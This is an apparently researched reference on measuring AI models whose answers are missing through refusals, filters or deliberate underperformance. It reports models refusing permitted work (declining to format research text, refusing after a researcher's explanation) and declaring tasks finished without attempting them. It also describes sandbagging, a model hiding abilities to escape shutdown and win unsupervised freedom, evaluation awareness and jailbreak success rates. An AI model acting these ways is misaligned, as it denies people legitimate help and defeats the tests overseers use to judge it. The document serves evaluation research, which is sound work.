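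Rewinding gives a model that refused another chance to do the task, which recovers some of the missing attempts. But the last branch then shows how the model responds to the approach that worked, so the model looks more willing than it was at first. Automatic reminders had a similar effect when the models worked alone. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus snapshot often declared a task finished without attempting it, but sometimes went ahead after two or three reminders.

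The Opus snapshot's output mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5's output never mentioned one, but its reasoning was hidden, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. When the models were shown pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test, they did little better than chance on everyday coding tasks, and the best was right 62% of the time. They recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests more easily, often because the stakes were so high. The study did not establish whether suspicion of a test caused any of the refusals.

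Souly and colleagues describe their results as "some evidence" against a tendency to sabotage, but caution that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught, or only after a trigger that the test did not include. They also note that their scenarios covered a narrow range of research and that they did not examine other risks, such as models sabotaging ordinary code or poisoning data.

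The models also refused requests outside the simulation. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help the institute's staff format the text of these scenarios. Its stated reason was that the research involved deception. On another project, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the Opus snapshot still refused.

### Evasion on an honesty test

Some honesty tests give credit for avoiding the question. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to be taken as true. Each of their 1,500 examples pressures the model to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement. To find out what the model believes, the researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question.

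Ren and colleagues define a model's honesty score as 1 minus the share of all examples in which it lied. They record evasion under pressure and inconsistent neutral answers separately and do not count them as lies. A model that always evades therefore gets a perfect honesty score, just as a model that always says "No comment" gets a perfect truthfulness score on TruthfulQA.

Evasion made a large difference to measured honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, the lowest rate among the ten models listed. Its honesty score, the share of examples in which it didn't lie, was therefore 73.4%. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results must have been evasions or cases without a consistent belief. When it had a consistent belief and made a clear statement, it lied at least 36% of the time.

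There is a good case for not calling evasion a lie. A model that avoids writing a false press statement behaves better than one that writes it, and Ren and colleagues set out to measure false statements, not omissions. The problem is reducing honest replies, lies and other results to one score. Their chart is much more informative because it shows the share of each.

Leniency towards inconsistent beliefs also makes it harder to compare small and large models. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so the test could detect lying in more of the examples. This might partly explain why Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores. One remedy is to leave out examples where a model has no consistent belief, as Ren and colleagues did when they compared how often models lie with how much those models value honesty.

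The published scores are for models from early 2025 and before, but researchers still use the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invent training methods to improve models' scores on safety benchmarks, and the paper names MASK as a public benchmark for deception. If a developer trained a model on the honesty score alone, the score could rise because the model had learned to evade. Comparing the share of evasions before and after training would reveal this.

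### Scoring refusals of harmful and harmless requests together

A tester can discourage blanket refusal by including requests that the model should answer. XSTest, an older benchmark with 450 prompts, does this. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the benchmark pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones to detect both excessive caution and unsafe help.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the firm's Safety Index, a larger version of this idea launched on December 1, 2026. The index combines five tests, one of which checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. For each model, it averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as political bias, where the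 right response is a matter of judgement.

How well a combined score discourages blanket refusal depends on its weights. Suppose a weighted average gives two-thirds of the weight to refusing harmful requests and one-third to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 67. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones scores 65, so it ranks lower although it is far more useful. Readers need to see both rates as well as the combined score.

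The index also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the API. This matters because Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place, but runs open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) without safety classifiers. These setups fairly reflect what a determined attacker would face in each case, but they favour the commercial models in a comparison of the models themselves, since some of the refusals may come from a filter.

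A refusal rate doesn't measure how harmful a model's answers are. Answering a dangerous request with useless advice lowers the rate as much as answering with a working plan. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, the data company Scale (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to grade the danger of the request separately from the danger of the reply, and to count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

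### When refusals deserve credit

Refusals that persist in real use prevent harm, and a safety score should give the developer credit for them. In the worked example, 2% is the right figure for harm per request if the model also refuses 80% of requests in real use. A tester who reported only that 10% of answers were harmful would hide most of the protection the model gives.

AgentHarm shows that some models' refusals withstand a jailbreak much better than others'. Without an attack, Llama-3.1 405B refused 91.2% of tasks, not much more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the jailbreak that cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate to 16.7%, Llama still refused 92.0% of tasks, and its harm score stayed at 4.3%. Llama's refusals are therefore better evidence of safety against that particular attack. But Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can retrain it to comply.

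More recent tests also show large differences between models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. On Scale's set of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a reply that broke the rules 44% of the time. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

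A test that stops at a model's first refusal can miss harmful information that the model would give later. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US government investigation in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first, but within 12 hours each had given information that the investigators considered usable for planning an attack.

Small differences in how often a safeguard fails add up over repeated attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimates the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25% chance against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers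 can ban suspicious accounts.

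## Do models withhold answers because they are being tested?

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of biology questions when ordinary users ask them, but only 60% when the same questions appear in a test. There are at least three possible explanations for the drop. The model may be withholding answers to achieve a result, such as a low score that lets it avoid retraining. It may have no such aim, but have learned in training to be cautious about anything that resembles a test. Or its owner may have designed it to decline test questions, for instance to get a low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

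A tester could check whether a model withholds answers to influence what happens after the test by changing only the consequences of its score. If the model declines more often when a high score leads to retraining than when it leads to release, its non-answers depend on those consequences. A model with this aim should also decline mostly questions it could answer well, because declining the others would not lower its score. Caution from training would instead depend on whether the prompt looks like a test, so it would also appear on harmless tasks, and in ordinary use when a user's message happened to resemble a test. If the owner arranged for answers to be withheld, the refusals would follow whatever the owner chose, such as a topic or a group of customers, and the best evidence would be in training data, hidden instructions or a filter's records. These explanations can overlap, since an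 owner could train a model to aim for a low score.

Most research so far concerns the narrower question of whether evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) makes the model refuse harmful requests more often.

### Putting a suspicion into the model's reasoning

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, each combined with a role-play jailbreak. They repeated this in eight settings with different clues about testing. Another model read the written reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned a test. In most cases, a model gave more safe responses in settings where it mentioned a test more often. This correlation does not show that one caused the other, because a clue such as a description of the scoring can make a model both mention the test and refuse.

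Memory had the largest effects. When the prompt included records of the five most recent test questions, mentions of a test rose from 21.7% to 55.3%, and safe responses rose from 35.9% to 64.1%. Five logs of ordinary conversations had no similar effect. The researchers controlled the memory, so the records caused the change, but perhaps not by making the model recognise a test. If the records contained earlier refusals, the model may have imitated them.

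A comparison of two reasoning models with two similar ordinary models gives another reason to doubt that models withhold answers because they are being tested. Adding the test records increased mentions of a test by 33 percentage points more in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones, but increased safe responses by only 1.5 points more. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the ordinary models, safe responses rose by 40 points, although mentions of a test rose by only 10.

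To get causal evidence, Fan and colleagues started each model's reasoning with a fixed text saying that the model was being evaluated. Without any other clues, this raised the share of safe responses by 33 percentage points on average. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 9% to 98%, but five of the 17 models changed by seven points or less. Such a text can therefore cause refusals in some models, though the experiment doesn't show how often models would think this unprompted, or whether another worrying sentence would have worked as well.

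The effect also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) had Qwen3-32B respond 500 times to each of the 55 harmful requests that made it voice the most suspicion of being tested. It refused 34.7% of the time when it voiced no suspicion, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety. The gap between the two kinds of suspicion was still 32 percentage points when they were compared within each request. These results are correlational too, since reasoning that is already heading towards refusal may be more likely to mention a safety test.

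Zhuang and Aranguri then inserted suspicions themselves. For each of 52 requests, they took a response in which the model had voiced no suspicion, replaced a sentence at a random point in its reasoning, and had the model continue from there 50 times. Each new sentence began "Wait, the user might be testing" and had one of 12 endings. The table shows five of these endings.

| Ending of the inserted sentence | Refused |
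|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "me for capabilities" | 55.9% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "me for safety" | 61.7% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

The study's main causal result is the 21.9-point gap between the first and last rows. But the sentence in the last row is close to an instruction to refuse, as Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge. The plain endings "for capabilities" and "for safety" differ by only 5.8 points, which is probably a better estimate of how much the purpose of the test matters by itself. One sentence about ability, "If I can generate such content", had the opposite effect, raising refusals to 61.6%, perhaps because it draws attention to the content. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed a similar overall pattern.

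The model refused in 42.3% of the 52 original responses, and it refused more often than that after each of the inserted sentences. This comparison is weaker because it relies on only one original response per request. The study also didn't test an inserted sentence unrelated to testing, and any interruption that begins with "Wait" might make a model reconsider.

The researchers also tried to remove suspicions that the model had voiced on its own. They had it continue from just before or just after the suspicious sentence and compared the results. In about two-thirds of the continuations without the sentence, the model voiced the same kind of suspicion again, usually within a few sentences, so the comparison gave no usable estimate of the sentence's effect. Zhuang and Aranguri note that earlier work on another model, Kimi K2.5, found that the sentence itself did change the outcome, so the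 effect may differ between models.

The same data put a rough upper limit on how much Qwen3-32B's voiced suspicions raise its refusal rate. On the 52 requests, it refused 46.3% of the time overall and 36.3% of the time when it voiced no suspicion. If the suspicions caused the whole difference, removing them would lower the refusal rate by ten percentage points on these requests, which were chosen to provoke suspicion.

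Qwen3-32B refused less when it suspected a capability test than when it suspected a safety test. A model trying to hide dangerous abilities should hold back most when it suspects a capability test, so none of this looks like an attempt to hide them. The pattern would fit a model that tries to give each tester what they seem to want, or one that has simply learned to associate words like "safety" with declining.

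### Separating awareness from refusal inside the model

When a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested and then refuses to answer, something else may cause both. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found neurons that were unusually active or inactive while a model wrote sentences about being tested, then fixed them at their average activity during other sentences. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 random neurons had little effect.

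Refusals also fell, but not at the same rate as mentions of a test. In QwQ-32B, fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced these mentions on AgentHarm, the benchmark of malicious agent tasks, but hardly changed refusals. When the researchers fixed more neurons, mentions stayed near zero and refusals kept falling. On another benchmark, SorryBench, the researchers looked at questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the change. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Removing mentions of a test can't explain the drop to 46.4%, because the model's responses to these questions had none to begin with.

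To divide up the decrease, Feng and colleagues compared three conditions on the same 440 SorryBench questions:

- In condition A, they left the model unchanged.
- In condition B, they fixed the neurons.
- In condition C, they fixed the neurons but restored their contribution to the refusal direction, the pattern of activity that separates refusing from complying.

If *R* is the refusal rate in each condition, the total change is

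*R*(B) − *R*(A) = [*R*(C) − *R*(A)] + [*R*(B) − *R*(C)].

The second bracket, the neurons' direct effect on refusal, made up 48–57% of the decrease. The researchers split the first bracket according to whether the unchanged model had mentioned a test. Responses that had mentioned one contributed 4–10% of the decrease, though the statistical uncertainty includes zero. The remaining 39–47% came from responses that had not mentioned a test. That share could reflect unspoken awareness of a test or other internal changes, so it is an upper limit on the role of unspoken awareness.

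This is causal evidence about the neurons, and it makes it much less plausible that the model refuses simply because it writes that it is being tested. The result is consistent with the jump from 9% to 98% that Fan and colleagues found in the same model, QwQ-32B, because a sentence about being tested can cause refusals when added to a response and still cause few of the refusals that normally occur. Fan and colleagues put the text into every response and used jailbroken requests, which the model otherwise seldom refused. In the neuron study, the model mentioned a test in only some responses, and it might have refused many of those requests anyway. The breakdown covers one model and one benchmark, and it depends on how well the researchers identified the refusal direction.

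Two informal studies also suggest that a prompt's wording affects refusals more than what the model writes about the prompt. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a forum post about 32,000 responses from six models, found that test-like framing in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness of being tested in the model's reasoning. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* tested models on rewriting 100 harmful queries as safe paraphrases. Adding “for AI safety research” increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied. A model has no obvious incentive to refuse such a task, so trained caution is the more plausible explanation, at least for these older models.

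Training seems to affect how often models suspect a test. Feng and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 from three successive stages of training. The model voiced suspicion at similar rates after the first two stages, in which it learned from examples and from preferred responses, but substantially more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They suggest that models may learn to anticipate what a grader will reward. This would explain the suspicion, but it doesn't show whether a model then pursues a particular score.

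### When almost every response involves a suspicion

The models in these experiments are well behind the leading commercial ones, which now very often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show whether the model withheld answers as a result. The institute's April study of research sabotage also left that question open.

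When 96% of a model's responses consider the possibility of a test, a tester can learn little by comparing them with the rest. Only about 40 in every thousand responses would be left for comparison, and those would probably come from unusual tasks. The problem resembles the failure of positivity that prevents corrections when a filter blocks every question of some kind.

Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 is more closely tied to behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. It found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how the choices changed or by how much. The objection is fair because the score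 could be the same whether the model refused, answered more carefully or took a risk because it thought nothing was real.

Another approach is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see what it does. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026), researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then shifted its internal activity, which made it act in tests as it would in real use. They knew the right result because they had created the difference themselves, but nobody knows it for a commercial model. The neuron study also gives a reason for caution, because if the shift acts directly on refusal too, the model will refuse less than it would in real use and a tester will overestimate the danger.

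Such a shift can also change the kind of suspicion the model voices. When Zhuang and Aranguri used a similar method to push Qwen3-32B towards awareness of being tested, suspicions of a safety test fell from 44% to 19% of all voiced suspicions, while suspicions of an ability test rose from 29% to 57%. A tester who reports only the change in total awareness would miss this.

### Sandbagging

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when instructed to, doing badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. These results are evidence that models can sandbag and that an owner could make them do so, but not that models choose to.

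A year later, the evidence was similar. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring if testers would miss many attempts. In an AISI exercise evaluating ten detection methods, published in December 2025, testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from genuinely weak ones.

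Some detection methods need access to the model's weights. One makes small random changes to the weights, which can improve the scores of a model that is holding back. Outside testers often see only the scores, so Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues worked out how a perfectly strategic agent would behave and what pattern its scores would show (*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, 2025).

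Their imaginary agent faces *T* tasks that measure dangerous abilities. On each task it chooses one of several actions, and each action has its own chances of producing low or high scores. The agent wants to do dangerous things, so a higher score is also a higher reward. But if its total score *h* reaches a safety limit, the testers shut it down and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below the limit, it is free to act without supervision for another *T*′ steps, with an average reward of *μ* per step. At any point in the test, the agent's prospects under its best plan are worth

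(expected reward during the rest of the test) + (chance of passing) × *T*′*μ*.

When its total is close enough to the limit, the agent will choose the action most likely to keep it below the limit if

*β* × (*h* + *T*′*μ*) ≥ *ε*.

Here *β* is the smallest amount by which that action improves the agent's chance of passing, compared with any alternative, and *ε* is the most the agent could gain during the test by doing something else. The bracketed term is what the agent would lose by failing, so a longer period of freedom after the test makes holding back more attractive.

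The proposed statistical test divides the probability of a sequence of scores if the agent were incapable by the probability of the same scores if it were sandbagging optimally. A high ratio is evidence that the agent is incapable. In the simulations, an incapable agent always takes the weakest action, which scores 0 on 95% of tasks and 90 on 1%. The most dangerous action scores 90 on 75% of tasks and 0 on 1%.

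Suppose a sandbagging agent would take the most dangerous action on the first task, while its total is still low. A score of 90 on that task is then 75 times as likely to come from the sandbagging agent as from the incapable one, and a score of 0 is 95 times as likely to come from the incapable one. On a task where the sandbagging agent would take the weakest action, both agents behave identically, so the tester can't use the score to distinguish them.

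How well the test works therefore depends on how often a sandbagging agent can safely show its ability. Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 50 tasks for each explanation. With a lenient limit of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, regardless of how long the agent expected to be free afterwards. With a strict limit of 100 points, which allows only one score of 90, the test became almost useless once the agent expected 100 steps of freedom. Strict limits make the agent hide its ability nearly all the time. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping an agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how much freedom it could have afterwards.

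The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to know the rules, want the dangerous outcomes and plan perfectly. The tester has to know the agent's possible actions, how likely each score is for each action, and what the agent believes about the limit and its later freedom. A real language model has no such list of actions, and the study did not test any language models. Dyer and colleagues also point out that an agent that knew about the test could sandbag in a different way to avoid detection.

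Non-answers pose a further problem because the test allows for only two explanations. A model that refuses every dangerous task out of trained caution would score zero on all of them, and the test would tend to classify it as incapable even if it could do them. A tester would have to add trained caution as a third explanation and work out what scores it would produce.

### Owners who make a model feign uncertainty

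A model's owner can make it withhold answers without the model recognising a test. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest institution that wants to deny a service to certain people. Many automated systems abstain when their confidence is low, which usually looks responsible. The paper shows that an owner can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting accurately for everyone. The model then abstains for that group, and the owner can blame uncertainty.

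Their proposed check relies on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of applicants from one district, but the lender has trained it to report only 60% confidence for them and to abstain below 75%. An auditor can run the model on a reference set of past applicants whose outcomes are known. Of the predictions with 60% confidence, about 60% should be right. If 90% are right, the model is less confident than it should be, and the lender may have lowered its confidence on purpose. The researchers add a cryptographic proof that the reported confidence comes from the model in use. The lender can provide this proof without revealing the model.

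The check can only detect poor calibration on the kinds of cases that the reference set contains. If applicants from the affected district make up a tenth of those for whom the model reports 60% confidence, and it is right about 90% of them but accurately calibrated on the rest, the overall share of right predictions is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%. An auditor could easily dismiss a difference of three percentage points. Some models are also underconfident by accident, so poor calibration is a reason to investigate, not proof of intent.

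Applying the check to a chatbot is harder because a bare "I don't know" comes without a confidence score, which a tester also needs to draw a risk-coverage curve. The check would also miss a measure, added by the model's owner, that makes answers worse without lowering the model's confidence, as Anthropic's undisclosed safeguard in Fable 5 might have done.

### Would a strategic model refuse?

A model trying to hide an ability would have good reason not to refuse, because a developer would notice the refusal and might test a version trained to comply. A wrong answer is less likely to prompt a second look because it looks like inability. A false "I don't know" would look like inability too, so it is also a more plausible strategy than refusing. On a safety test, however, refusing is the result a strategic model would aim for, so it is harder to rule out that a refusal is strategic.

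The evidence that models choose by themselves to abstain or refuse as a strategy is weak. The experiments provide good evidence that clues about testing can make some models refuse more, but they don't show that the models do so in order to achieve a result. They also deal with harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse anyway. The evidence for strategically wrong answers is more direct, because researchers have shown that some models give them when instructed or trained to. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also reports that some models reason about how to respond strategically in tests.

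That conclusion could change quickly, because much of the evidence comes from reading what models write as they reason, and AISI warns that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. For now, a tester who finds extra non-answers should look first for a filter, an instruction from the owner, or wording that triggers trained caution. If none of these explains them, the next step is to repeat the test changing only the stakes, which none of these studies did.

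## How far can results be bounded without guessing the missing answers?

A tester can work out how much missing answers could affect a model's accuracy without knowing why the model withheld them. Counting all the missing answers as wrong gives the lowest accuracy the model could have had on the full test, and counting them all as right gives the highest. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds around 1990 for studies in which some outcomes are unknown.

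If a model answers a share *s* of all questions correctly and leaves a share *m* unanswered, its forced-answer accuracy is at least *s* and at most *s* + *m*. The range is as wide as the share of missing answers, so it spans five percentage points at 95% coverage and fifty at 50% coverage. The method also works for tasks with partial credit, as long as the score has a fixed minimum and maximum.

### Bounds for Claude Fable 5.1

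Vals AI reported how many tasks a fallback model helped with after Claude Fable 5.1's safety filter was triggered. The ranges below treat all of those tasks as missing. They are calculated from the published figures, and Vals AI did not report them.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Missing (fallback-assisted) | 195 | 23 |
| Solved without help | 28 | 211 |
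| Worst-case range | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
| Selective accuracy | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Published score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |

The Terminal-Bench result is fairly precise despite the filter. The SRE Bench result gives almost no information about what the unfiltered model can do, although both single scores for it look like ordinary results. The 41.8% score is correct for the unfiltered model only if Fable 5.1 would have done as well on the blocked tasks as on the others. The 22.9% score is correct only if it would have solved exactly as many of the blocked tasks as the fallback models did, which was 32 of 195.

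Vals AI gives an uncertainty of ±2.6 points for the 22.9%, which reflects only the limited number of tasks. Running ten times as many tasks of the same kind would reduce that uncertainty, but if the filter still blocked three-quarters of them, the worst-case range would still be 74 points wide. Adding a 95% margin of error at each end to account for both kinds of uncertainty widens the SRE Bench range to roughly 7% to 89%.

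A tester can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. If the unfiltered Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well on the blocked tasks as the fallback models (Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8), the lower end on SRE Bench rises to 22.9%. If the blocked tasks were no easier for Fable 5.1 than the rest, the upper end falls to 41.8%. On Terminal-Bench, the same two assumptions give a range of 85.0% to 86.5%.

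The first assumption is reasonable but not certain. On Vals AI's index of AI research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 35.0% and Opus 5 scored 32.1%, but Fable 5.1 led on only four of the five tasks. A newer model can therefore be better overall without being better at every kind of work. The second assumption has less support, because the filter reacts to a task's subject, which may have little to do with its difficulty.

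### The cautious end depends on the claim

Someone who claims that a model is competent, for example at coding, should use the lower end of the range, which counts missing answers, including refusals, as wrong. That scoring is lenient when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as on a virology test, so such a claim should use the upper end, which counts missing answers as right.

In the earlier virology example, refusing 15% of the time lowered a model's score from 0.89 to 0.76, below the threshold of 0.80. The worst-case range is 0.76 to 0.91, so the test can't show that the model is below the threshold.

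The number of refusals that a claim of inability can tolerate depends on how well the model does when it tries. If its average score on attempted tasks is *p* and the threshold is *t*, the upper end stays below the threshold only if

*m* < (*t* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

With a threshold of 0.80, a model that scores 0.50 on the tasks it attempts could refuse almost 60% of all tasks and still fall below the threshold, even if every refused task were given full marks. A model that scores 0.77 could refuse only 13%.

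The upper end assumes a perfect score on every refused task, which no model is likely to achieve. A model that refuses often will therefore rarely pass a check based on the upper end, even if it is harmless. The developer can usually get the missing answers by testing a helpful-only version. Outside testers often have no such version, but they can at least report the upper end and say that the result is inconclusive.

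### Bounds on the difference between two models

When two models both have missing answers, each has a range of possible accuracy on the full test. The first model's smallest possible lead over the second is the low end of its range minus the high end of the second's. Its largest possible lead is the high end of its range minus the low end of the second's. In the earlier example, Model C skipped 30 physics questions and a filter blocked 30 of Model D's biology questions. C's accuracy is between 60% and 90%, and D's is between 48% and 78%. C could therefore be anywhere from 18 points behind D (60 − 78) to 42 points ahead (90 − 48), and it was actually nine points behind.

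The width of this range is the sum of the two models' missing shares, so it can be impossible to rank two models even when the gap in each score seems tolerable. Some rankings are still possible when the gaps are small. On Terminal-Bench, ignoring sampling error, Fable 5.1 without its filter ranks above any model that attempted everything and scored below 79.0%, and below any such model that scored above 87.6%.

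Many testers instead compare the models only on questions that both answered. Even though the questions are identical, this can favour the model that is better at skipping questions it would get wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 36 of these are the same. The first model attempts all 100 and gets 60 right. The second answers only the 60 it can get right. The comparison therefore covers only those 60, on which the second model scores 100% and the first scores 60% (36 of 60). Both models would get 60 right on the full set, but the comparison leaves out every question the second would get wrong. The worst-case bounds put the second model's lead between 0 and 40 points, which includes the true value of zero.

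### A comparison with uneven refusals

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to reply more warmly and compared them with the original versions. The warm versions made more mistakes on factual and medical questions, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". They excluded refusals from three of the four tests and counted them as correct on the fourth, which covered disinformation.

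Refusal rates differed widely between versions of the same model. Out of 14,000 replies to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the original Llama-70B refused 633 times, the warm version 50 times, and a version trained to be cold 710 times.

When comparing two versions of a model, the researchers seem to have dropped any question that either version refused. The original Llama-70B's accuracy on unmodified questions is 78.46% in the comparison with the warm version and 78.25% in the comparison with the cold one. Dropping questions this way would produce such a difference, because the warm and cold versions' refusals would remove different questions.

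Here the bounds support the study's conclusion. Across all four tests, refusals removed at most 1,031 of about 44,700 pairs of replies from the Llama-70B comparison, or 2.3%. At most, the missing pairs could change the difference in error rates by about 2.5 points. The warm version's error rate was about six points higher on average over the 18 kinds of prompt, so it would still be higher.

On MedQA alone, missing pairs could change Llama-70B's result by just over five points, compared with an average rise of 8.6 points across the five models. A reader can be fairly confident that the warm versions did worse, but less sure how much worse they did on any one test.

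### Trimming bounds

If both models leave many questions unanswered, worst-case bounds are usually too wide to be useful. The economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds in 2009, in a study of whether a US job training programme raised wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme could change who had a job. A simple comparison of wages would therefore mix the programme's effect on pay with its effect on who was working. Lee estimated the effect only for people who would have had a job with or without the programme.

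The equivalent group on a test is the questions that both versions of a model would answer. The method requires the two versions to face the same questions, or randomly assigned ones. It also requires monotonicity, which means that the change from one version to the other can add answers or remove them, but not both. For example, if warmth training removes some refusals, it must not create any new ones.

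The MedQA counts can illustrate the steps. The original Llama-70B answered 13,367 times and the warm version 13,950 times. Under monotonicity, the warm version answered everything that the original answered, plus 583 more. Nobody knows which 583 of its answers are the extra ones, so the tester removes that many in two ways:

- Removing 583 wrong answers gives the warm version's lowest possible error rate on the shared questions.
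- Removing 583 right answers gives its highest.

Suppose, for illustration, that the original model got 20% of its answers wrong and the warm version 30%. After trimming, the warm version's error rate is between 26.9% and 31.3%, so warmth raised the error rate on the shared questions by 6.9 to 11.3 percentage points.

The gain over worst-case bounds is small in this example because there were few refusals. It is much larger when two versions each leave many questions unanswered, at similar rates. If one answers 60% of the questions and the other 58%, the tester trims only a thirtieth of the first version's answers, and the bounds on the difference are about 3.4 points apart, compared with 82 points for the worst-case bounds. But the narrower result applies only to questions that both versions would answer, not to the roughly 40% that neither would.

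Monotonicity is a strong assumption, and the warmth study shows how it can fail. Warmth training made Llama-70B refuse less often on MedQA but more often on the trivia test, where refusals rose from 18 to 80. Monotonicity probably failed within single tests too. Outside the disinformation test, the original and warm versions of the five models refused 3,625 times in total. If monotonicity had held within each test for each model, there would have been 734 cases in which both versions of a model refused the same prompt. Judging by the number of replies that Ibrahim and colleagues analysed, there were only about 230. Some of the mismatch could be due to chance, since the models' replies varied from run to run.

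The monotonicity assumption is even less plausible for two unrelated models. One may decline physics questions and the other biology questions, as C and D did, and the bounds from trimming could then exclude the true value. The assumption is much safer when comparing the same model under a loose and a strict filter, provided the strict filter blocks everything the loose one does.

### Finding the tipping point

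Tipping-point analysis, a common check in clinical trials, starts from the conclusion and asks what the missing answers would have to be like to overturn it. If a model has overall accuracy *s* and a missing share *m*, it catches a rival with accuracy *r* when its success rate on the missing questions reaches

*u* = (*r* − *s*)/*m*.

In the first example in this reference, Model B got 16 fewer questions right than Model A and skipped 30 hard ones. B would tie with A if it got 16 of those 30 right, a success rate of 53%. It got only 30% of the hard questions it attempted, so A's lead is fairly safe if difficulty explains which questions B skipped.

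On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 would need to solve 26% of the blocked tasks to reach 30% overall, and 53% of them to reach 50%. The fallback models solved 16% of the blocked tasks, and Fable 5.1 solved 42% of the unblocked tasks. An overall score of 30% is plausible, but 50% would require the blocked tasks to be easier for Fable 5.1 than the unblocked ones.

If both models have gaps, the tipping point depends on two unknown success rates. D overtakes C if its success rate on its own missing questions is more than 40 points higher than C's on the questions C skipped. A difference that large is plausible because D got 40% of the physics questions that C skipped, while C got 80% of the biology questions that D's filter blocked, which suggests that C's missing questions were much harder than D's. A tester who didn't know the subjects of the missing questions might think such a difference unlikely.

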